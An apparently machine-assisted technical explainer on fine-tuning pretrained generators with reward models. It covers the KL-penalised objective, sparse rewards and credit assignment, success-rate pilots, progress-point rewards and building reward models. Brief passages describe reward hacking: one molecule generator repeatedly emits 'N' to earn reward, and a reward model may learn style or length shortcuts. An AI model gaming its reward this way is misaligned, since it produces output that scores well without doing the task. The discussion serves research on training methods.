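# Fine-tuning pretrained sequence generators with reward models: sparse rewards, credit assignment and diversity

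## From a pretrained generator to a reward-trained one

A pretrained sequence generator is a model that has learned from a large body of existing sequences to predict what comes next. It produces new sequences by repeating such predictions. The most familiar kind writes text. In reward fine-tuning, the generator produces complete sequences, a fixed rule or a learned reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use it to make chatbots follow instructions, to raise the share of mathematics problems a model solves, and to steer molecule generators towards useful compounds. A sequence may contain tens of thousands of choices but usually receives only one score, at the end, so it is hard to know which choices to reinforce. Training for high scores can also narrow the generator's range of outputs.

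### The generator as a policy

Generators work in tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. In text a token is a word or part of one; in a melody it can be a note. Write x for the prompt and y for a sequence of n tokens. The generator π gives y the probability

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences. An autoregressive generator computes these factors one at a time, sampling a token from each next-token distribution before computing the next. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of next-token terms. Whatever the training method, a sequence can therefore become more likely only if at least one of its tokens becomes more likely in its context.

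In reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by trial and reward, a policy is any rule that picks an action in a given state. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes a generator in these terms, with the tokens so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next prefix is always the current one plus the chosen token, so a policy that only writes has no outside environment whose responses it must learn. A generator that calls tools or talks to people does have one, so *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes such agents turn by turn. The state includes the conversation and a partly visible environment, and the action is a complete response of many tokens.

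Many generators besides chatbots fit the description. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) grouped text, music and molecules together. A molecule generator can output SMILES strings, which represent compounds as characters. Amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. A route generator outputs a trip as a list of road segments. Robot and driving policies output tokens that stand for movements or for points on a planned path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers several that developers tune with rewards, including IRL-VLA, whose reward model is learned. Tool-using agents generate searches, commands and code. The product above does not describe some driving models, which refine a whole path at once instead of generating it from left to right.

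### What imitation leaves out

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both train a model to imitate example sequences by raising the log-probability of each next token in the example. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two problems with this in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model continues only human-written prefixes during training but continues its own output in use, where early mistakes lead to contexts that did not appear in training. The second is that the loss scores tokens one by one, whereas users judge the whole sequence. For example, a translation that omits a single "not" has the wrong meaning even though nearly every word is correct.

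A model can predict held-out sequences accurately and still generate poor ones. The melody generator in *Sequence Tutor* predicted the next note of held-out songs with 92% accuracy, but when it composed on its own, 63% of its notes fell in passages that repeated one note excessively. The paper's molecule generator wrote valid SMILES strings only about 30% of the time.

Ranzato and colleagues ran a comparison that roughly separates the two faults. One of their baselines, Data as Demonstrator, feeds the model its own words during training but keeps the word-by-word loss. Their own method, MIXER, also trains on a score for the finished sentence. On German–English translation, plain imitation scored 17.74 BLEU (overlap of short word runs with a reference translation), Data as Demonstrator 20.12 and MIXER 20.73, so most of the gain came from exposure to the model's own words. On headline writing,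 Data as Demonstrator scored 12.18 ROUGE-2 (the share of the reference's word pairs that reappear), below plain imitation's 13.01, while MIXER reached 16.22, so the gain came from training on the whole-sequence score. These were small recurrent networks, and the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current models.

The same experiments gave early evidence that training on one score can lower another. The headline-generation model that Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 in BLEU, below the imitation model's 8.16, while the one they trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

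### One score, many decisions

Scoring the generator's own finished sequences addresses both faults but makes the reward sparse. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) writes the usual reward as zero at every token before the last and R(y) at the last. Rewards can also be sparse across samples. If a problem has one right answer and the generator never finds it, every sample scores zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

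The generator must be pretrained because there are too many possible sentences to search from a random start. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the number of possible sentences is 10,000 raised to the power of the length. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for learning from sampled rewards, to converge from a random start. Their method, MIXER, starts with a model trained by imitation. It first applies the reward only to the last two or three words of each sentence, then extends it backwards until it covers the whole sentence.

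A final score also does not show which steps earned it. Working that out is the credit assignment problem. Standard training uses one scalar in computing every token's advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected things went. The advantages along a sequence therefore tend to share a sign, as *S2T-RLHF* observes, and they distinguish poorly between individual decisions. If a solution contains an error but recovers and ends up correct, training reinforces the error along with the rest.

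Longer outputs make this worse. According to Zhang, an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on competition problems. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and fails, dozens of sound later actions receive the same penalty.

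### What "token-level" can mean

The labels "token-level", "sequence-level" and "trajectory-level" don't distinguish between three separate design choices in these methods. The first is the unit that is scored, such as a whole response, a reasoning step or a turn. The second is the unit that receives credit, meaning the stretch of tokens that shares one advantage. The third is the unit whose probability the algorithm compares before and after an update, in order to weight or limit the change.

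GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) is a variant of GRPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a value function, which estimates the expected final score from each prefix. A process reward model scores intermediate steps.

| Method | Scored | Credited | Updated |
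|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | whole response | whole response | token |
| PPO with a value function | whole response | token | token |
| GSPO | whole response | whole response | whole response |
| Process reward model | step | step | usually token |

GRPO's updates are therefore token-level, but its credit assignment is not. The unit that receives credit can also depend on how the problem is framed. *SPPO* (2026) treats the entire response as a single action, so its value function only needs to estimate how solvable the prompt is. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats the complete response in each turn as one action, so a single-turn task has one decision and one reward, and only multi-turn tasks involve a sequence of decisions.

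RL on language models usually optimizes a token-level objective, even when the reward scores only whole responses. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked out when this is sound. Large training runs often sample responses from a slightly older copy of the generator. Correcting for this requires weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current generator to its probability under the older copy. This ratio is a product with one factor per token, and it varies too widely to use for long responses. Token-level methods instead weight each token by its own factor. If each factor is 1 + δₜ and every δₜ is small, the product is close to 1 + Σδₜ, and the token-level gradient matches the sequence-level one to first order.

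The approximation is accurate only when each δₜ is very small. For a response of 1,000 tokens, if every δₜ is 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If every δₜ is 0.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. The generator being trained must therefore stay very close to the one that produced the samples. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between the two generators to repeated updates on one batch and to numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GSPO instead computes one ratio per response, a geometric mean over the tokens, so that the correction applies to the whole response, as the reward does.

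The approximation justifies using a sequence's score to update its tokens, but credit assignment remains unsolved because every token gets the same score, whether it helped or not.

### The objective and its optimum

The standard objective rewards high scores and charges for drift. Let π₀ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from which training starts. The aim is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

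where the expectation runs over sequences that π itself produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over those same sequences. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves probability onto sequences that were rare under π₀. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out how this looks token by token: the KL charge falls due at every step, and the reward-model score arrives only with the token that ends the sequence.

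The best possible π has a closed form. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the derivation for whole agent trajectories, and it takes three lines. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and write the objective as one sum over sequences:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ]

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

Now define π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all sequences and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting gives

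J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

A KL divergence has a minimum of zero, reached only when its two arguments are equal. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals π\*. This tilted distribution is the reference model with each sequence's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalized.

β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of drift from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A earns a reward of 0, and B and C earn 1 each.

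| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| β = 10 | 57.6% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| β = 1 | 35.6% | 48.3% | 16.1% |
| β = 0.25 | 2.7% | 73.0% | 24.3% |

A large β keeps the generator close to the reference, while a small one moves nearly all the probability onto the rewarded answers. B and C have equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in a three-to-one ratio for every positive β. An answer with zero probability under the reference would also stay at zero. With no penalty, the split between B and C would not affect the objective, and a generator that never produced C could still be optimal. When a single sequence has the highest reward, the unpenalised optimum puts all probability on it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this happens even with a flawless reward function and perfect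 exploration.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This reading is useful in practice because it separates two kinds of failure. The target π\* may be wrong because the reward does not capture what people want, or training may not reach π\*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, measured the second kind on a sentiment task with a known reward. They estimated the optimum by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their policy was still well short of that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

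The last equation also lets us compare reward training with imitation. SFT minimises KL(data ‖ π), which averages over the examples, while penalised RL minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), which averages over the generator's own output. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use the standard names for these, forward and reverse KL, in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*.

### From translation scores to verifiable rewards

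The first rewards were formulas, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which MIXER used in 2015. A year later, *Sequence Tutor* used rules from a textbook on melodic composition, and it already penalised the generator for drifting from a frozen pretrained model. Repeated notes fell from 63% to almost none, and listeners preferred the new melodies. The method worked less well on molecules. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a standard score for drug-likeness dropped from 0.678 to 0.417 because the generator had shifted towards simple, carbon-heavy compounds. At one stage, the generator was rewarded for repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule N, until Jaques and colleagues added a penalty for short strings.

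For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations, fitted a reward model to their choices, and then tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 against it. Tuned with 5,000 such comparisons, the model produced continuations that labellers preferred to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL term to keep the outputs varied and coherent, and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pattern for chat models.

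Researchers then went back to training without a learned reward model wherever a program could check the answer. DeepSeek-R1 learned to produce long chains of reasoning from a reward based only on whether its final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Researchers now also use such verifiable rewards to train agents on tasks with a testable outcome. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the penalised objective is the same for learned and verifiable rewards, and only the source of r differs.

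But many current recipes leave the penalty out. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists those for the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. His group also settled on β = 0 for TMax, its recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, after tests in which a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward. Lambert attributes the shift partly to verifiable rewards, which are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model, and partly to long agent runs, where drift from the sampling policy causes more trouble than drift from the starting model. When β is zero, the tilted distribution is no longer the optimum, and only the training procedure itself can keep the generator near its starting point.

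## Checking that the generator can earn any reward

In theory, the tilted distribution raises the probability of a top-scoring sequence however rare it is under the reference model. In practice, training can only reinforce successes that appear among its samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from such training, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Every group of samples failed because the task was too hard for the model, not because of a bug in the code.

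Poor credit assignment is a different problem, which arises only once some samples succeed. Developers often address both problems by adding intermediate rewards. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that this is the field's usual response when final scores become uninformative. But step-level rewards computed from the generator's own successes don't help when no samples succeed.

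### Two problems that look alike

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested reinforcement learning on a graph puzzle. Several paths run outwards from a central node, and the model must write out the one that leads to a named endpoint. With ten paths of ten nodes each, their 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the answer. They tried a plain group-relative method and three methods meant for sparse rewards: VinePPO, which estimates credit step by step; a reward for progress as measured by a second policy; and an objective that asks for at least one success in N attempts. The success rate was still zero after training with each of the four. On an easier version, with three paths of three nodes, the model started at about 20%. All four methods then solved the task, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than the plain method.

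VinePPO credits a step by comparing the success rates of continuations sampled from just before and just after it. If every continuation fails, the step gets zero credit. Prakash and Buvanesh also sampled continuations from more capable policies, which had 65% and 85% accuracy on the hard puzzle. These gave non-zero credit about half the time or slightly more, but the model being trained still failed and often repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the more capable policies behaved too differently from the model being trained.

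### Measuring the success rate

A short pilot before training can tell which problem a run will face. Let p be the probability that one sample for a given prompt succeeds. Draw N samples, count the c successes, and estimate p as c/N. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds, equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting c/N into that formula gives a biased answer, so the standard estimate is

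pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include a success. With 2 successes in 64 samples it puts pass@16 at 44%, while the direct formula gives 40%. (How to read changes in pass@k after training is a separate and disputed matter.)

GRPO learns nothing from a group of G samples unless it contains at least one success and one failure. The share of groups that have both is

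1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a 99% success rate is as uninformative as one with 1%. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that at least 80% of groups should be mixed, which for groups of 16 means a p between about 10% and 90%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses a looser threshold, the p below which most groups provide no gradient, which is about 4% for groups of 16. At the worst point of training in that paper, 85% of groups had no gradient.

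A single success also gives an unreliable update, because it reinforces whatever that sequence happened to contain. The update compares the average direction of the successes with that of the failures, and *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the variance of the success average is inversely proportional to the number of successes.

On long tasks, a generator may rarely earn any reward even if it usually passes each sub-step. If a task has 50 required sub-steps and the generator passes each independently with probability 0.9, its success rate is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and a group of 16 contains a success about 8% of the time. With 100 sub-steps, the success rate falls to about 0.003%, and only one group in roughly 2,350 contains a success. Small improvements on each sub-step can therefore make a large difference. Raising the probability to 0.95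 on the 50-step task would increase the success rate to 7.7%, and 72% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

The pilot should report these numbers for each prompt. If a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate is 10%, but no group contains both successes and failures. The length limit also affects the success rate, because a truncated answer counts as a failure. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) allows samples of up to 32,000 tokens for this reason.

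p can be above zero even if every sample in a pilot fails. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on p is 17% after 16 failures and no successes, and 2.3% after 128. Qu and colleagues selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts. In a later evaluation, the same model solved 0.57% of them at the first attempt and 7.4% within 16 attempts. Ordinary reward training on these problems alone then raised the first-attempt rate to 13.6%. For problems like these, training may need only more samples per prompt.

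### Rewarding progress through a reference solution

When p really is close to zero, samples may still make partial progress. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward this progress using one reference solution per problem. A language model first turns the solution into a list of reasoning points, which are intermediate results that later reasoning can build on. In a word problem, one point might be "derives that Clearwater Bay has 8 private middle schools". The last point is the final answer, called the goal.

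During training, each sampled trajectory is cut into segments, either at turns or into chunks of equal length. A judge, usually another language model, reads the trajectory up to the end of each segment and counts how many of the n points it has reached. Call this count φ(s) for a partial trajectory s. The reward for segment t is the number of newly reached points:

rₜ = φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)

Simply counting the points a trajectory reaches would favour the reference solution's route. With ten points, a trajectory that reached the answer by a different route might score 1, while one that reached six intermediate results and then stopped would score 6. Fu and colleagues therefore build a graph of which points depend on which, and also count a point as reached once the trajectory has reached everything that depends on it. Every point is a prerequisite of the answer, so a trajectory that answers correctly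 earns all n points, whatever its route.

Their main proof depends on this shortcut rule. The segment rewards add up to the final value of φ, because φ starts at zero and the intermediate terms cancel. This total never exceeds n, and it equals n only when the trajectory reaches the goal. The expected total is therefore n exactly when the policy reaches the goal with probability one. The pass/fail reward has its maximum under the same condition, so if at least one policy meets it, the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

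If no perfect policy exists, the two rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy solves a ten-point problem 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 3 points, while another always earns nine points but never reaches the answer. The second policy scores higher on the point reward, and the first scores higher on the pass/fail reward. Even when a perfect policy exists, the proof does not cover how the point reward ranks the imperfect policies that occur during most of training. Potential-based shaping, an older way of adding intermediate rewards, takes partial credit back from failed trajectories, but under the point reward those trajectories keep it. Fu and colleagues add the pass/fail reward to the point reward in most of their experiments.

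### Noise and the length of the task

Fu and colleagues also worked out how the noise in the gradient grows with the task. They measure it by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average gradient divided by the gradient's standard deviation across trajectories. In their model, the policy attempts one point per turn and reaches it with a fixed probability q once the prerequisites are in place. They compare three rewards. The sparse reward is given only for reaching the goal, the trajectory-level reward gives every token the fraction of points reached, and the turn-level reward credits each turn with its own point.

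| Reward | Independent sub-problems | Each step depends on the last |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | q^(n/2) | q^(n/2) |
| Trajectory-level | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Turn-level | √n | constant |

The entries show how the ratio scales with n, leaving out constant factors. For the sparse reward, the average gradient shrinks roughly as q^n but its standard deviation only as q^(n/2), so the noise becomes much larger than the signal as n grows. Averaging over N trajectories improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so the number of trajectories needed for a given precision grows as 1/q^n. At q = 0.9, 1/q^n is about 190 for 50 points and 38,000 for 100. For the trajectory-level reward, the number of trajectories needed grows only in proportion to n.

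Turn-level rewards do best when the sub-problems are independent, because every turn adds its own evidence. In a strict sequence, most trajectories stop early, so extra steps at the end add little. Turn-level rewards can do even worse when a long chain of steps must succeed before many others become available at once, in which case the turn-level ratio can fall to 1/√n. The general theorem excludes this case through conditions on how strongly the points are correlated, and guarantees a ratio of at least the order of 1/log n when those conditions hold. When steps depend on each other, the turn-level estimate also gives a turn no credit for the later points it makes reachable.

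### Results on long tasks

Two synthetic tasks match the columns of the table. In Multi-Countdown, the model must solve n separate arithmetic puzzles. In Matrix Manipulation, it must apply n operations to a matrix in order. On both tasks, the model trained faster with turn-level point rewards than with sparse rewards, and the gap grew with n. The gap grew more slowly on Matrix Manipulation, as the theory predicts.

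These tasks have natural turns and exact checks for every sub-problem. GSM-Infinite, a generator of artificial word problems, has neither, so Fu and colleagues split each response into four chunks and used a Gemini model as the judge. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens at three problem lengths.

| Training signal | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
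| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, same credit for whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment-level points were slightly worse than final-answer rewards on the shortest problems and about twice as good on the longest. Rewarding segments for being logically correct did not help on the longer problems, perhaps because a segment can be correct without making progress toward the answer. The gain at n = 24 depends on two training details. Success fell from 19.1% to 6.3% without the added final-answer reward, and to 7.1% when advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, as is normal in GRPO. Both are below the 9.1% from final-answer rewards alone.

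The hardest test used 382 competition-style mathematics problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts with an 8,000-token limit. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token limit, under which it never solved any of them, and evaluated it with 16,000 tokens. GRPO left pass@1 at 0.4% and pass@8 at 2.3%, the same as the starting model. Point matching raised them to 3.5% and 14.8%, a large relative gain, though the model still failed most of the problems. Without the shortcut rule, point matching reached 2.1% and 9.3%, and a version that rewarded points only in the reference order did worse than the starting model on pass@1. About 95% of trajectories gave a usable training signal, compared with 0.2% under sparse rewards.

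The method had little advantage on ordinary mathematics problems, where the model already solved 42% of the test set. It scored 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO and 46.1% for a method that rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more likely.

The proof does not cover the 4,000-token experiment, because no policy can be optimal for the final answer if the answer does not fit within the limit. The best strategy in that case is to collect as many points as possible. The resulting model still made good use of a longer limit later. When Fu and colleagues trained with 8,000 tokens, the model learned to guess early and stop. Its pass@8 was lower (12.5%), but its pass@1 was slightly higher (3.9%).

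### Imitation, easier tasks and partial solutions

Point matching needs a reliable reference solution for every prompt and a judge that can recognise its steps. When Qu and colleagues tried to make samples more random by adding a bonus for varied next-token choices, the randomness grew out of control and the model solved no more of their hard problems.

More imitation data can raise p before reward training starts. In *Beyond Policy Optimization*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on trajectories built with stronger models for text-based household, science and shopping tasks. Average success rose from 44.9% to 80.6%. Adding synthetic tasks in order of length raised it to 85.2%, and fine-tuning on the model's own successful trajectories raised it to 88.2%. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that imitation followed by GRPO beat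 GRPO alone by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points on software and research tasks.

Imitation can also do harm. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on full reference solutions to the hard problems, it reached a pass@1 of only 2.0%, against 13.6% for reward training alone. Fu and colleagues' model fell from 51% to 10% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after imitating written solutions. The successful cases used complete trajectories of an agent at work, whereas the harmful ones used finished solutions, which read very differently from the model's own long reasoning. Even when a model succeeds often enough after imitation to learn from rewards, reward training can make it worse. Wang and colleagues' model succeeded on 77.7% of unfamiliar science tasks after imitation, but GRPO then lowered this to 64.4%.

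Adding easier tasks to the training set helped in one study and hurt in another. Prakash and Buvanesh added puzzles with five paths of five nodes, and their model learned to solve the puzzle with ten paths of ten nodes. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones, and pass@1 on the hard set fell from 13.6% to 8.2%. With about 1,000 easy problems, it fell to 2.2%. They attribute this drop to ray interference, in which a model keeps improving on problems where it already earns reward while its progress on others stalls.

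The difference seems to be whether the easy task exercises the skill that the hard one needs. A model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on the five-by-five puzzle solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten puzzles. By contrast, training on puzzles with only two paths taught the model to explore two branches and then answer, which was useless on the larger graph. A developer can test for transfer with little compute by training on the easy tasks for a while and then measuring p again on the hard ones.

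Starting from a partial solution helps when the generator can complete a task from partway through but not from the beginning. Similarly, MIXER (2015) at first applied the reward only to the last few words. Qu and colleagues put the opening of a reference solution in the prompt, choosing the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. They trained on equal numbers of prompts with and without these openings, and never trained the model to imitate them. On the original hard problems, pass@16 reached 42.5%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary reward training. When the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, adding the openings raised pass@1 from 2.2% to 14.0%. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from earlier sampled trajectories instead, and likewise excludes them from the gradient.

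What the model learns from the helped prompts must carry over to the original prompts. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate any of the given opening, it did better on the helped prompts and worse on the originals. They think restating the early steps teaches the model to reach them unaided. Some problems are still too hard with help. Fu and colleagues screened 601 problems, and their model failed all 16 attempts on 219 of them when given ten paragraphs of the solution.

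In long agent tasks, the obstacle to earning a reward may come partway through. Hou and colleagues intervene only when every sample in a group fails. A stronger model picks a point in one failed trajectory and writes three short continuations from there. The model in training then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation. It learns to imitate only the continuations that led to a success, with more weight on those that did so more often. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.7%, against 15.9% with GRPO and 24.4% with imitation followed by GRPO. It also learned to solve 18.9% of the training tasks it had initially failed, against 8.1% with GRPO. Imitating the stronger model to the end of the task reduced the SWE-bench score to 22.3%.

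### Graded rewards in place of pass or fail

A graded reward model estimates progress directly and needs no reference solution. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, applied this to a simulated household robot that had learned by imitation. A language model split each task into subgoals, and a vision-language model judged from camera images how far the robot had got. The full method also rewarded the policy for confident action choices. On a task of finding and picking up an object, it succeeded 70.7% of the time, against 65.2% for the best method with a pass/fail reward. With the progress estimate alone, success was 68.0%.

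The robot succeeded on 14% of these tasks before any reward training, so there were already successes for pass/fail rewards to reinforce. However, PIRLNav, another method that uses pass/fail rewards, scored zero on the same task. A starting success rate above zero therefore does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will learn.

Progress estimates can be wrong in ways that a pass/fail test cannot. Yong and colleagues reward only new highs in estimated progress, so one falsely high estimate gives an undeserved reward and blocks later deserved ones. In a sequence such as 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the 0.9 probably means that the vision model misidentified another object as the target. Yong and colleagues discard isolated spikes by comparing each estimate with its neighbours, but this filter would not remove a mistake that persisted for many steps. They also use the vision model only to initialise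 the value function, for less than 0.5% of training.

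## Building the reward model and testing it under optimisation

A sequence-level reward model takes a prompt x and a finished sequence y and returns one score, r(x, y). It is usually a pretrained language model with a single-number output in place of its next-token output. Developers fit it to preferences between sequences, to labelled outcomes or to demonstrations. During fine-tuning, it must score sequences unlike those in its training data, because each update pushes the generator towards sequences that score higher.

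### Preferences, outcomes and demonstrations

Preferences suit qualities that people can compare but not measure, such as the helpfulness of a reply. A labeller sees two sequences for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the labeller picks y₁ over y₂:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

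A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. If the labeller preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.13 when the model ranks the pair correctly with a score gap of 2, and 2.13 when it ranks the pair wrongly with the same gap, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt does not change it. The scores can therefore rank answers to one prompt, but they cannot show whether those answers are better than the answers to another prompt.

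Labelled outcomes do give scores an absolute meaning. They suit cases where each sequence has its own result, such as whether a customer's problem went away or how strongly a molecule bound to its target. For a yes/no label z, equal to 1 or 0, the usual loss is cross-entropy, and for a measured quantity it is squared error:

L = −z log σ(r) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r))

L = (r − z)²

Each sequence needs only one label and doesn't have to be compared with another. But labellers must use the scale consistently, and accuracy is misleading when successes are rare. If 2% of sequences succeed, a classifier that always predicts failure is 98% accurate. The reward can be either the raw score r or the probability σ(r). The probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the damage from an abnormally high score, but it barely distinguishes good sequences from very good ones. For example, raw scores of 4 and 6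 become 0.982 and 0.998.

Demonstrations are useful when there are many examples of good behaviour and no ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain them. In its maximum-entropy form, it assumes that the demonstrations come from the tilted distribution with β = 1, which is π₀(y) exp(r(y)) / Z. The loss is their negative log-likelihood, without the part that does not depend on r:

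L = −E_demo[r(x, y)] + log E_π₀[exp(r(x, y))]

Minimising this loss raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of generated sequences, especially those that currently score well. A common shortcut is to train a classifier to tell demonstrations from the generator's samples. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's raw score is log(p_demo(y) / π₀(y)). Using this score as the reward in the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives exactly p_demo, the same distribution as perfect imitation. In practice, the method differs from imitation because the generator trains on its own complete sequences, as the city route generator TrajGPT-R does with a reward learned from recorded trips. However, the classifier can reward any feature that distinguishes the demonstrations, including their formatting.

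### A trajectory reward model for tool use

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, built a preference-based reward model without human labellers. Their system, AutoTraj, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and a code interpreter. They sampled two trajectories for each of 10,000 questions. Of the 20,000 trajectories, 8,413 reached the right answer, and 5,938 of those also did well on a quality score. The score is weighted 40% on the absence of words such as "maybe" and "recheck", 30% on closeness in length to the shortest correct trajectory, and 30% on lack of repetition. A 32-billion-parameter model tried to repair the remaining trajectories and succeeded with 7,178. They paired each repaired trajectory with its original, labelled the original as rejected, and trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

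During reward training, a badly formatted response gets a reward of −1 and a wrong answer gets 0. A right answer gets up to 1 for its overlap with the reference answer, plus 0.2 times the reward model's score if that score is positive. The total cannot exceed 3.

The average score across four test sets was 34.95 with the trajectory reward and 28.97 without it. Most of this difference comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved seven of the 30 mathematics problems with the trajectory reward and one without it. The gains on the other three sets were between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The ablation is therefore evidence of a small benefit on most tasks, but the size of the benefit on hard mathematics remains uncertain.

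The reward model could also learn shortcuts from its training pairs. The larger model wrote every preferred trajectory and none of the rejected ones, so the reward model could learn to recognise a writing style. About 79% of the pairs contrast a right answer with a wrong one, but during reward training the reward model scores only right answers. The final generator averaged 251 tokens per trajectory, compared with 531 without the trajectory reward, which is consistent with a quality score that favours short texts.

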